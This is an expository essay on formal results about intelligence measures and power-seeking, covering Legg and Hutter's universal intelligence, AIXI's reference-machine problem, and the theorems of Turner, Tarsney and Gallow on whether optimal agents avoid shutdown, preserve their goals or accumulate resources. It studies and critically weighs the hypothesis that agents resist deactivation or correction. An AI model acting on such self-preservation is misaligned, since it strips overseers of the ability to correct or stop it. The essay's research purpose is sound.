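A similar argument applies to universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that one can choose the weights symmetrically so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. Suppose every environment has a twin of equal weight that shows the same observations but gives reward 1 − r wherever the original gives r. Suppose also that V is a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1, as in their version of the measure, and that no environment ever stops. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both twins, even if it responds to everything else it observes. If it gets a value of v in one, it gets 1 − v in the other, so it averages 1/2.

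### The choice of reference machine

Universal intelligence weights environments by the length of their descriptions, which depends on the reference machine. Chess takes a long program in most programming languages, but one could design a language in which a single symbol means "chess". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an extreme version of this, which Hibbard first published in 2009. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a reference machine on which every agent π scores between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε. For instance, the machine could have a one-bit program for μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2, and require extremely long programs for all other environments. If μ is chess, Deep Blue would rank near the top.

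Leike and Hutter showed that even AIXI can score close to the minimum. Whatever action AIXI performs first, there is an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 while many simple agents score close to 1. One can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI itself a bad reference machine. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some particular policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy unless it expects very little reward from it, so it never learns that the belief is false. They also proved that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of the measure's reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

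POWER has the same weakness. In the eight-state environment, a distribution that gives enough weight to one goal ranks the dead end first, much as a reference machine can rank Deep Blue first. In the discussion after Turner's talk, habryka objected that power seemed to appear only under a very specific choice of weights. Turner replied that in an environment with finitely many states, one can stay fairly neutral about goals by spreading probability as evenly as possible over reward functions, or by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He conceded that he didn't know what the even spread would be over infinitely many goals. Legg and Hutter have to deal with the infinite case, and they use simplicity in place of an even spread.

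One reply is that changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This is often good enough for prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because with enough data the predictions no longer depend on it. Leike and Hutter explain that this reply doesn't work for AIXI, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad outcome never gets the data that would correct that expectation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no comparable guarantee for AIXI. The reply helps even less with the intelligence score itself, because the score's weights are fixed from the start and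 don't change with data.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and suggested restricting the choice to simple machines. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test by randomly sampling programs from one simple machine. They report that the model behaved as expected and that minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. Because it was the first and only machine they tried, they had some hope that it wasn't special, but they describe it as just one data point.

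But it is hard to say which machines are simple without already having a machine to measure simplicity on. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that an acceptable machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but they object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the requirement also might not exclude machines with dogmatic priors. If ε is 0.001, such a machine needs at most 10 extra bits to simulate the original one. In the other direction, the bound grows with the length of the policy's description, which is short for a policy like doing nothing.

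These results prove that bad machines exist, but they don't show that an ordinary programming language is one of them. I expect the crude learner to beat Deep Blue on most machines that anyone would choose in good faith. We have much less reason to be confident about how two agents that are good at different things would rank, because that depends directly on how much weight each kind of environment gets.

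### Does a high score describe an ability or a pursuit?

Legg and Hutter's score is based on V(π, μ), the reward the agent actually collects, although the word "ability" in their sentence suggests that the score describes what an agent could do. An agent that could win every game but doesn't respond to rewards gets no credit for the games it could have won.

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, or without any desire to use its intelligence. They set these cases aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They are interested in the intelligence that appears when an agent has an objective that it "actively pursues". In their framework, that objective is always to maximize reward, but different environments reward different things.

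An agent that works against the reward gives a stronger reason to read the score as a measure of how well an agent pursues reward. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward and so gets the lowest possible score. They note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since reversing the rewards turns a minimizer into a maximizer. In the example with two buttons, a minimizer also has to guess in the first round, then uses what it learned to press the wrong button every time, so it averages 1/4. It learns exactly as much as the maximizer that averages 3/4, and differs only in using that knowledge to avoid reward.

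A middling score is ambiguous for the same reason. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that several agents can be combined into one whose score is the weighted average of theirs. The combined agent performs like one that randomly chooses at the start which of them to be. An equal mixture of the maximizer and the minimizer would average 1/2 with the two buttons, the same as an agent that presses left forever. So a low or middling score doesn't imply a lack of ability.

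The best argument for reading a high score as an ability is that the formula doesn't depend on how the agent produces its actions. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and repeating one arbitrary action from then on. This works because discounting makes the later rewards negligible if k is large enough. The agent never compares the consequences of different actions. For the first k steps it acts as if it wanted reward, and after that its actions don't depend on reward at all.

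The philosopher Ned Block used the example of an enormous table of answers to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it performs well across a huge range of environments. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure performance, but it means that one can't infer from the score alone that an agent selects its actions because they promote a goal. A table of that size is physically impossible, so a real system with a high score would have to work differently, probably by modelling its environment and choosing among actions. Pursuit of reward during the test is therefore a plausible explanation for a real system's high score, though it doesn't follow from the definition.

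Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under weak technical conditions, every measure of this type equals performance in a single environment that is a mixture of all the others, up to a constant factor. We could therefore describe any high scorer, even the table of stored actions, as pursuing the single goal of collecting reward in the mixture. But like the route planner's supposed goal of giving correct directions, this description need not help us predict anything new.

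The score does have one fairly direct implication for power. The environments in E include many with irreversible mistakes, such as a version of the town in which the island gives no reward and the ferry never returns. An agent that kept boarding such ferries, despite evidence of where they went, would lose reward in all of these environments. A very high scorer must therefore usually keep valuable options open when its rewards depend on them. It must also give them up when doing so earns more reward, for example by taking the ferry as soon as it has good evidence that the island has the highest rewards. Both predictions apply to an agent that is receiving rewards and responding to them. The score does not measure what the same system would do at the ferry ramp if no rewards were arriving and nobody had given it a destination.

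## Pac-Man: what the first theorems prove about optimal players

In the game Pac-Man, a player moves through a maze eating pellets and dies if they touch a ghost. Turner and colleagues consider a position where going left kills the player immediately and the other directions keep the player alive. They keep the game's rules but remove its score, then ask which direction is optimal as the reward function varies. They prove that, for most reward functions, a player who maximizes long-run average reward does not go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the original score.

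In this version of Pac-Man, a dead player stays forever in a "game over" state that shows the maze as it was at the moment of death. Dying in the top corner is therefore a different ending from dying near the pellets. Going left, into the ghost, leads to exactly one ending, while the other directions lead to thousands, some of which may also be deaths. Surviving now matters because it keeps those other endings available, and even a player who wants to die in the top corner has to get past this ghost first.

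### Orbits and "most"

A simplified version of the game has only five states. From the start, going left leads to the left ending. Going right leads to a corridor, where the player chooses between a top ending and a bottom ending. The player cannot leave an ending. If the player maximizes average reward per step over an endless game, the rewards of the start and the corridor make no difference, because the player passes through each at most once. Going left is then optimal when neither of the other endings has a higher reward.

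Suppose a reward function gives 5 to the left ending, 3 to the top ending, 2 to the bottom ending, 1 to the corridor and 0 to the start. Its *orbit* is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging these rewards among the states. Five different rewards can go to five states in 120 ways, so the orbit has 120 members. The left ending is the best of the three endings in 40 of them, and one of the two right-hand endings is best in the other 80.

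A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, formed by making the same swap in every reward function it might produce. If the distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same range, as in the eight-state environment, swapping leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member.

Turner and colleagues write that one quantity is at least as large as another for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first quantity strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. In the orbit of 120, going right is better for 80 members and going left is better for 40. If a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, its orbit has only five members. Going right is better for two of them and going left for one. The other two, which reward only the start or only the corridor, are ties and don't count for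 either side.

This definition is strict because it must hold in every orbit, but lenient because a tie is enough. It also counts each member of an orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to choose some members than others.

### Why the smaller set can't win the count

The proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose we can swap some pairs of states so that every option in the smaller set trades places with an option in the larger set. In the cut-down game, swapping the left ending with the top ending does this. The argument then has four steps:

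1. Start with any reward function that favours the smaller set, such as 5 for left, 3 for top and 2 for bottom.
2. Swap the rewards, which gives 3 for left, 5 for top and 2 for bottom.
3. The larger set now includes everything the smaller set used to offer, so its best option is worth at least 5. The smaller set now offers only what its partner used to offer, so it is worth at most 3. The new reward function therefore favours the larger set.
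4. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Each member of the orbit that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger set.

Step 3 amounts to a chain of inequalities between the best values in the two sets, before and after the swap:

new small ≤ old large < old small ≤ new large

The larger set is optimal for more reward functions because it contains options that the swap does not match with any in the smaller set. In the orbit of 120 reward functions, the swap pairs the 40 for which the left ending is best with the 40 for which the top ending is best. The bottom ending is best for the remaining 40, before and after the swap, so going right is optimal for all of them.

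The same chain holds if each term is an average over a distribution of reward functions, so the proof also works for POWER and doesn't depend on which goals anyone has.

With 1,000 endings to the right and a different reward for every state, going left would be optimal in only one of every 1,001 members of an orbit. The 2021 theorems guarantee only that left can't be optimal more often than right. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million suitable swaps would imply a stronger tendency than one swap, and leave the question open. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds lower bounds that grow with the amount of power at stake.

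### Comparing positions

To apply this argument to whole policies, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its *visit distribution*, a list of how much discounted time it spends in each state. A policy's value is the time in each state multiplied by that state's reward, added up over all states.

In the eight-state environment with γ = 0.5, an agent in the lower left state has two options. It can stay, which puts 2 units of time in the lower state, or it can alternate, which puts 1.33 units in the lower state and 0.67 in the upper. An agent in the lower right state has the same two options for its own pair of states, and it can also move up and stay there, which puts 1 unit in each. If we swap each left-hand state with its counterpart on the right, the two left-hand options become two of the three right-hand options, so the right-hand options *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones.

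Proposition 6.6 applies to any two states related in this way. At every discount rate, the state whose options contain the copy has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions over reward functions. The copy can leave out *dominated* options, which are never the single best option for any reward function. If the state containing the copy also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

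The margin can be narrow. Suppose two of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the others have 0, which gives 28 possible reward functions. For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, the lower right state has more POWER in 11 of them, the lower left state has more in 9, and the two are equal in 8. If only one state has a reward of 1, the lower right and lower left states each have more POWER in 2 reward functions.

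Each comparison also covers only two states. For most reward functions, the terminal state has no more POWER than the lower left state, and for most, the lower left state has no more than the lower right, but these need not be the same reward functions. When only one state has a reward, no member of the orbit ranks all three states strictly in that order.

Proposition 6.12 covers the limit as γ approaches 1, where only long-run behaviour matters. It replaces visit distributions with long-run patterns, meaning the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state, such as all of it in one state or half in each of two. If the patterns available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated patterns available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, however long the agent takes to reach the best pattern.

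Part 1 of Proposition 6.9 compares two actions by the expected POWER of the states they lead to. It requires that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, and that the agent can't return to its starting state after taking the action with fewer options.

These three results would hold in an environment with no agent in it. They would also hold if the agent moved at random.

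### Comparing what is optimal

Part 2 of Proposition 6.9 compares how likely two actions are to be optimal. An action's probability of being optimal is the chance that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. Again, the options after the first action must contain a copy of the options after the second. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states that lie beyond the two actions. Under these conditions, the first action is at least as likely as the second to be optimal for most distributions, at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase, where optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away because breaking it strictly reduces the available options.

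Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns for an agent that maximizes average reward. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the remaining non-dominated patterns, then for most distributions optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Regular environments often meet these conditions. For example, in a building with three similar rooms, each room contains a copy of the patterns in the others, so any two rooms together contain more patterns than the third.

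Having two possible endings helps the player only if the player can choose between them. Suppose the corridor in the cut-down game led to the top or the bottom ending at random, with equal odds. No swap of states can turn the certainty of the left ending into an even gamble, so the symmetry is broken and the theorem no longer applies. Going right would beat going left by 2 to 1 among reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, but would lose by 2 to 1 among those that give 0 to one state and 1 to the rest.

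Corollary 6.14 covers Pac-Man. It applies to any state in which an agent could stay forever, as long as at least one other such state is within reach. For most distributions, policies that maximize average reward are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the given state. If there is a third such state, the reverse is not true.

The corollary restricts only where an agent stays. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay in that particular spot, but may cross it many times. A terminal state is different because an agent can't pass through it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether when the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, and that the Pac-Man player tends not to go left.

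Thorstad gives a reward function for the eight-state environment that makes shutdown the best choice. It gives 3 to the terminal state, 2 to each state in the left-hand pair, 1 to each state in the right-hand pair, and 0 to the other three. Rearranging these rewards among the states gives an orbit of 1,680 reward functions. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is worse than some other ending in most of these (1,210), ties for best in 149, and is the only best ending in 321, or nearly one in five.

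The table sorts the results by what they compare.

| Result | What it compares | Discount rate | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Any | Position |
| Proposition 6.9, part 1 | Expected POWER after two actions | Any | Position |
| Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | Limit at 1 | Position |
| Proposition 6.9, part 2 | How often two actions are optimal | Any | Optimal behaviour |
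| Theorem 6.13 | How often optimal policies end in two sets of patterns | Average reward | Optimal behaviour |
| Corollary 6.14 | How often optimal policies end in one given state or elsewhere | Average reward | Optimal behaviour |

### When the powerful position is a detour

Optimal policies are not always more likely to move to the position with more POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which an agent can go north or north-east. When γ is 1 and rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3. Yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and north-east with a probability of 2/3.

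A simple road layout produces the same numbers. The northern road leads to a hilltop, where a traveller can stay forever or continue to a crossroads. The north-eastern road goes straight to the crossroads. From there the traveller must go to either a lake or a wood and stay there forever.

From the hilltop, the traveller can settle in any of three places, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. From the crossroads, the traveller can settle in only two of those places, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. But a patient traveller should go north only if the hilltop itself is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the traveller spends an hour on the hilltop that would be better spent at the lake or the wood.

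POWER depends on how much better one position is than another, averaged over reward functions, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often it is better. The hilltop is the best place for a third of reward functions, and for those it beats the next best by 1/4 on average. For the other two-thirds, the hilltop's extra option adds no value. The average advantage is therefore a third of 1/4, or 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

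Part 2 of Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to this layout because the lake takes longer to reach by way of the hilltop, so the northern options don't contain a copy of the north-eastern ones. We can't use Theorem 6.13 to compare the two roads as separate sets of destinations either, because both lead to the lake and the wood. The theorem does apply to a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of endings, one containing a copy of the other. At such a fork, the same branch tends both to be optimal and to offer more POWER. Turner and colleagues think these forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

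The detour shows that a claim about positions doesn't always carry over to behaviour, even for a perfect agent with a goal.

### From optimal policies to intelligent agents

The results about optimal behaviour are, strictly, results about reward functions. To predict how machines will behave from these results, Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. This step assumes both that such agents can find the best course of action for a reward function and that they act on that reward function.

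Like the route planner, a program that can play Pac-Man perfectly under any scoring rule has only an ability. Until somebody gives it a scoring rule and control of the joystick, the theorems don't imply that it will avoid going left.

Turner and colleagues study optimal policies partly because reinforcement learning researchers try to bring learned policies closer to optimality. They also note that a theory of what is optimal across many reward functions is useful when people know the environment in which they will deploy a system but not its exact rewards, for example because they plan to add rewards for curiosity. The theory is also useful for reasoning about future systems whose details nobody knows. It bears on the dispute that the theorems were meant to clarify, because the proofs use symmetries in the environment and don't assume anything like human ambition.

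The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover only finite environments in which the agent observes the full state, whereas in most real tasks it observes only part of the state. They also concern optimal policies, and in large environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Its authors expect the main conclusions to generalize, but caution that they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

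The paper's discussion of shutdown still assumes that the agent has a goal. It considers an intelligent agent that "optimizes average reward for some objective", and concludes that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Turner and colleagues then conjecture that, when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this conjecture. An agent could seek POWER in order to benefit humanity or save the whales, so a tendency to seek POWER doesn't by itself imply a tendency to harm anyone.

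Turner goes further in his thesis, writing that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. This conclusion requires more than the mathematics. The theorems count rearrangements of rewards, so one also needs a reason to think that real goals are spread over those rearrangements in a similar way. The agent must also pursue its goal competently. Turner assumes this openly when he answers common objections to worries about AI, asking readers to suppose that people have built superhumanly intelligent agents which optimize a specified or learned objective.

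### Patience

An optimal agent may not tend to keep its options open if it doesn't care about the future. When γ is 0, an agent at the start of the eight-state environment compares only the three states it could enter next (the left entry, the right entry and the terminal state) and ignores the pairs of states beyond the two entries. If the three rewards are independent uniform draws, each state has a one in three chance of being best, so shutting down is as likely to be optimal as either of the other moves.

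For an agent that maximizes average reward in the same environment, the probability that going right is optimal is about 47%, compared with 29% for going left and 24% for shutting down. The agent is equally intelligent in both cases, since it acts perfectly in each, and only its patience differs. Shutdown is still optimal for almost a quarter of the goals because this environment offers only a few alternatives.

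Part 2 of Proposition 6.9 holds at γ = 0 only because a tie satisfies the definition of "most". The average-reward results concern the opposite extreme, where γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously in this limit, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for the probability of being optimal to future work.

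### Goals about outcomes and goals about actions

The theorems also assume that rewards depend only on states, so two policies that lead through the same states have the same value. Suppose a Pac-Man player makes three presses, each left or right, and pressing left first is fatal. After death, the screen stays frozen whatever the player presses. Suppose also that if the player survives, every sequence of presses produces a different sequence of screens.

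First, let each goal assign a value to each complete sequence of screens. Dying gives the player one possible sequence, and surviving gives four. If all the values are different, surviving is optimal in four out of five rearrangements of those values. With 50 presses instead of three, surviving allows 2⁴⁹ sequences, or about 563 trillion, and dying still allows one.

Suppose now that each goal assigns a value to each sequence of three button presses. A player who presses left first dies at once but can still press the buttons, so four sequences begin with left and four begin with right. Such a player can still fully achieve the goal of pressing left, then right, then left. Swapping the sequences that begin with left for those that begin with right turns any goal that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore contains equal numbers of the two kinds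 of goal, and this remains true with 50 presses.

A modeller can turn the first case into the second without changing the game, by adding a record of past presses to each state's description. The theorems still apply, but the two sides now have the same number of options. The tendency to survive therefore depends on goals that ignore at least some differences between sequences of actions.

Many goals are like this. Someone who wants a clean floor or a won game usually cares about the result, not each movement that led to it. But some goals are partly rules of conduct, such as "stop whenever the operator asks". An agent can follow this rule by shutting down, however many outcomes it gives up by doing so.

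## A decision tree with randomly drawn goals: when more power predicts the choice

The Pac-Man theorems apply to agents that add up rewards over an endless series of steps. Tarsney wanted results that assume less about an agent's goals and its situation, so he used finite decision trees. At some nodes of a tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is selected at random with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome, and the agent assigns a utility to each one.

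A *strategy* specifies what to do at every choice node, and may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which gives the probability of each final outcome. An agent at a node can therefore choose from a set of lotteries, and it has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when that set is wider. He makes "wider" precise in four ways and asks which of them predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

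### Drawing the goal at random

Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility, so it pursues its goal by assumption. A route planner waiting for an address is not an agent of this kind. What varies is the goal, which comes from a probability distribution over utility functions that satisfies three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so no outcome is favoured in advance.
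- It is *regular*. With utilities between 0 and 1, every region of possible utility functions that has some volume also has some probability, so no kind of goal is ruled out.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goal.

The conditions are meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals. They don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or uniformly distributed. Tarsney calls an expected-utility maximizer with a goal drawn this way a *random agent* and assumes it breaks ties at random.

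Suppose we rank positions in decision trees and offer a random agent a choice between two of them. The ranking is *weakly* instrumentally convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

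### More lotteries, and room in every direction

Under Tarsney's first power relation, *inclusion*, one position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. In an example added here, the possible outcomes are a bicycle, a canoe and a piano. The agent can take the bicycle or the canoe in the left-hand room, and any of the three in the right-hand room. If it likes the piano best, it goes right. Otherwise the rooms are equally good and it tosses a coin. With independent uniform utilities, it goes right with a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

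Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. No agent can prefer the smaller set, because the larger one contains all of its options. The proof that some agents prefer the larger set relies on convexity. The set of available lotteries is convex because an agent can randomize between strategies. For any lottery outside such a set, some utility function ranks it above everything inside. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and regularity gives this group a positive probability.

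The second relation, *interiority*, is stricter. The smaller set must lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary. For example, suppose an old machine offers three prizes. It delivers the one the agent asks for half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A new machine delivers the requested prize 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The agent does better with the new machine unless it values all three prizes equally.

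Interiority is absolutely convergent. When a smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of a larger one, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set. This is because the larger set also contains a lottery that differs from the agent's favourite in the smaller set only by shifting a little probability from a prize the agent likes less to one it likes more.

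### The charge of triviality

Tarsney responds to Gallow's objection that power can be defined in a way that makes it useful by definition. He points out that Gallow's definition depends on the ends an agent happens to have, whereas his own relations compare sets of lotteries without reference to the agent's ends. He concedes that his first two results are elementary, but gives two reasons for thinking that the results matter.

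One is that they imply an agent will take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent can keep the old machine or try to get the new one, with some chance of ending up with only a piano. If it gives the bicycle a utility of 1 and the other prizes 0, the old machine is worth 0.5 and the new one 0.8, so it will accept any risk of failure below 37.5%. If it gives both the bicycle and the canoe a utility of 1, the machines are worth 0.75 and 0.9, and it will accept any risk below about 17%. Interiority guarantees that every agent with a non-uniform utility function will accept some risk, but how much depends on its goal.

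The other reason is that the relations cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers at least as much. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries either, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer. He adds that resources such as money, energy or computing power may expand the set in every direction, though he calls this connection more tenuous.

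This seems a good reply to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't show that the results apply to real choices. An agent that survives and does nothing may still affect the world, for instance because other people react to its presence, and acquiring resources usually takes time. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off something that another action would leave open. He still thinks the relations can be useful approximations, just as Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free.

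### Relabelling the outcomes

To compare more positions, Tarsney allows outcomes to be swapped, much as the 2021 theorems allow with states. Under *permuted inclusion*, one position has more power than another if, after some swap of outcomes, its lotteries include all of the other's and at least one more. A position that offers a bicycle or a canoe then has more power than one that offers only a piano, because swapping the piano with the bicycle makes the second position's only option one of the first's.

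This relation is only weakly convergent. Symmetry implies that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But the additions might appeal only to agents that would have chosen the copy anyway. Tarsney's counterexample, with the three prizes as its outcomes, works like this:

| Option | Bicycle | Canoe | Piano |
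|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up leads to one lottery, while going down lets the agent choose between two. The first lower lottery is the upper one with the bicycle and canoe swapped, so going down offers strictly more power in this sense.

The piano has the same chance in every lottery, so the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers the canoe or the bicycle. An agent that prefers the canoe goes down and takes the second lottery. An agent that prefers the bicycle goes up, since both lower lotteries give the bicycle a smaller chance. By symmetry, an agent with randomly drawn goals goes down exactly half the time.

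The averages tell a different story. They are computed here, for independent uniform utilities, and are not in Tarsney's paper. Any fixed lottery is worth 1/2 on average, so that is the average for going up. An agent that goes down can get the first lottery, also worth 1/2, and can improve on it by switching to the second if it prefers the canoe. Switching moves 1/6 of the probability from the bicycle to the canoe, so

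average achievable value of down = 1/2 + 1/6 × average of max(c − b, 0)

= 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/6 = 19/36

where b and c are the utilities of the bicycle and the canoe. This is about 0.53. Agents that prefer to go down gain 1/9 on average by doing so, and agents that prefer to go up gain only 1/18. Down has the higher average because its supporters gain twice as much, although they are no more numerous.

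A higher average achievable value therefore isn't enough to predict the choice, even for a perfect goal pursuer. In the earlier hilltop example, the traveller had to spend an hour at a less attractive place to take the road with more POWER. Neither branch of this decision tree involves such a detour.

Under Tarsney's fourth relation, *permuted interiority*, more power again predicts the choice. This relation requires the larger set to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, with room around the copy in every direction. Tarsney proves that the relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent. His proof considers an agent that is indifferent between the smaller set and its copy. Because there is room around the copy, this agent strictly prefers the larger set. So do some agents that slightly prefer the smaller set to its copy, which makes the larger set the more likely choice.

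In a variant of this tree, the upper branch is unchanged, but the second lower lottery is replaced by the freedom to move 1/60 of the probability in the first lower lottery from any prize to any other. With independent uniform utilities, the agent now goes down 8/15 of the time, or about 53%, because agents that only slightly prefer the bicycle also go down. Yet the average achievable value of going down is only about 0.51, less than in Tarsney's version, where the agent goes down less often.

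| Relation | When A has more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more | Chooses A more often |
| Interiority | A offers all of B's lotteries, with room in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Chooses A at least as often |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Chooses A more often |

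### Why no ranking covers every choice

These relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney considers a measure that would rank them all. It averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to each set. He proves that no complete ranking, including this one, can be even weakly convergent.

The proof uses two positions. With three prizes, the first lets the agent strike one prize off the list and get each of the others with a probability of 1/2. The second lets it favour one prize, which then has a probability of 3/5, while each of the others has 1/5. (With n outcomes, the first gives each remaining outcome a probability of 1/(n − 1). The second gives the favoured outcome 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2).)

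If almost every possible agent is easy to please, most agents see two prizes worth about 1 and one worth about 0. Such an agent gets about 1 in the first position, by striking off the bad prize, and about 4/5 in the second, by favouring a good one. If almost every possible agent is hard to please, with only one prize worth having, a typical agent gets about 3/5 by favouring that prize and 1/2 by striking off another. Both populations can satisfy the three conditions, so any ranking of the two positions, even a tie, is a wrong prediction for at least one population.

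The measure Tarsney considers gives about 0.69 to striking a prize off and 0.65 to favouring one, so it fails to predict the choice of agents that are hard to please. POWER can rank any two positions given a distribution of goals, but the ranking may change with the distribution. With independent uniform utilities, a random agent would strike a prize off two-thirds of the time.

Tarsney concludes that different goals call for different kinds of power. An easy-to-please agent wants protection from a few bad outcomes, and a hard-to-please agent wants to make a few good ones more likely. To predict what an agent will do in choices like this, one has to know something about where its goals came from.

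### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His agent, a superintelligence called Sia, has desires about possible "worlds", which are complete ways things could turn out. He assumes that every world has the same expected value for her, that values above and below this level are equally likely, and that her desire for one world is independent of her desire for another. Tarsney doesn't assume the last two.

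Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, or either of any two complete plans. Each possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which worlds that were above the average are equally far below it and vice versa, so her preference is reversed. Even so, Gallow finds three tendencies.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the value of a sure outcome varies more across possible Sias than the value of a gamble, which averages over several worlds. The sure outcome is therefore more often the best of three or more options, and also more often the worst. Given one sure outcome and two coin tosses between separate pairs of worlds, she would choose the sure outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

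In many decisions she also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first prize. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. If the values of the three worlds have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

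Her third tendency is to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first prize only if it is the best of the five. If the prizes' values are identically distributed, she therefore waits on the first day four times out of five.

This resembles power-seeking, but Gallow denies that it is. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices. So a tendency towards more choices is not a tendency towards survival. He also doubts that eliminating humans would give Sia more choices, since other agents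 tend to force decisions on her. The results of technology and cognitive enhancement are hard to predict, so the first tendency may count against them.

Gallow adds that an option can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The two remarks are compatible because Tarsney's definitions involve a choice between two options, where "more likely" means a probability above one half, while Gallow allows any number of options.

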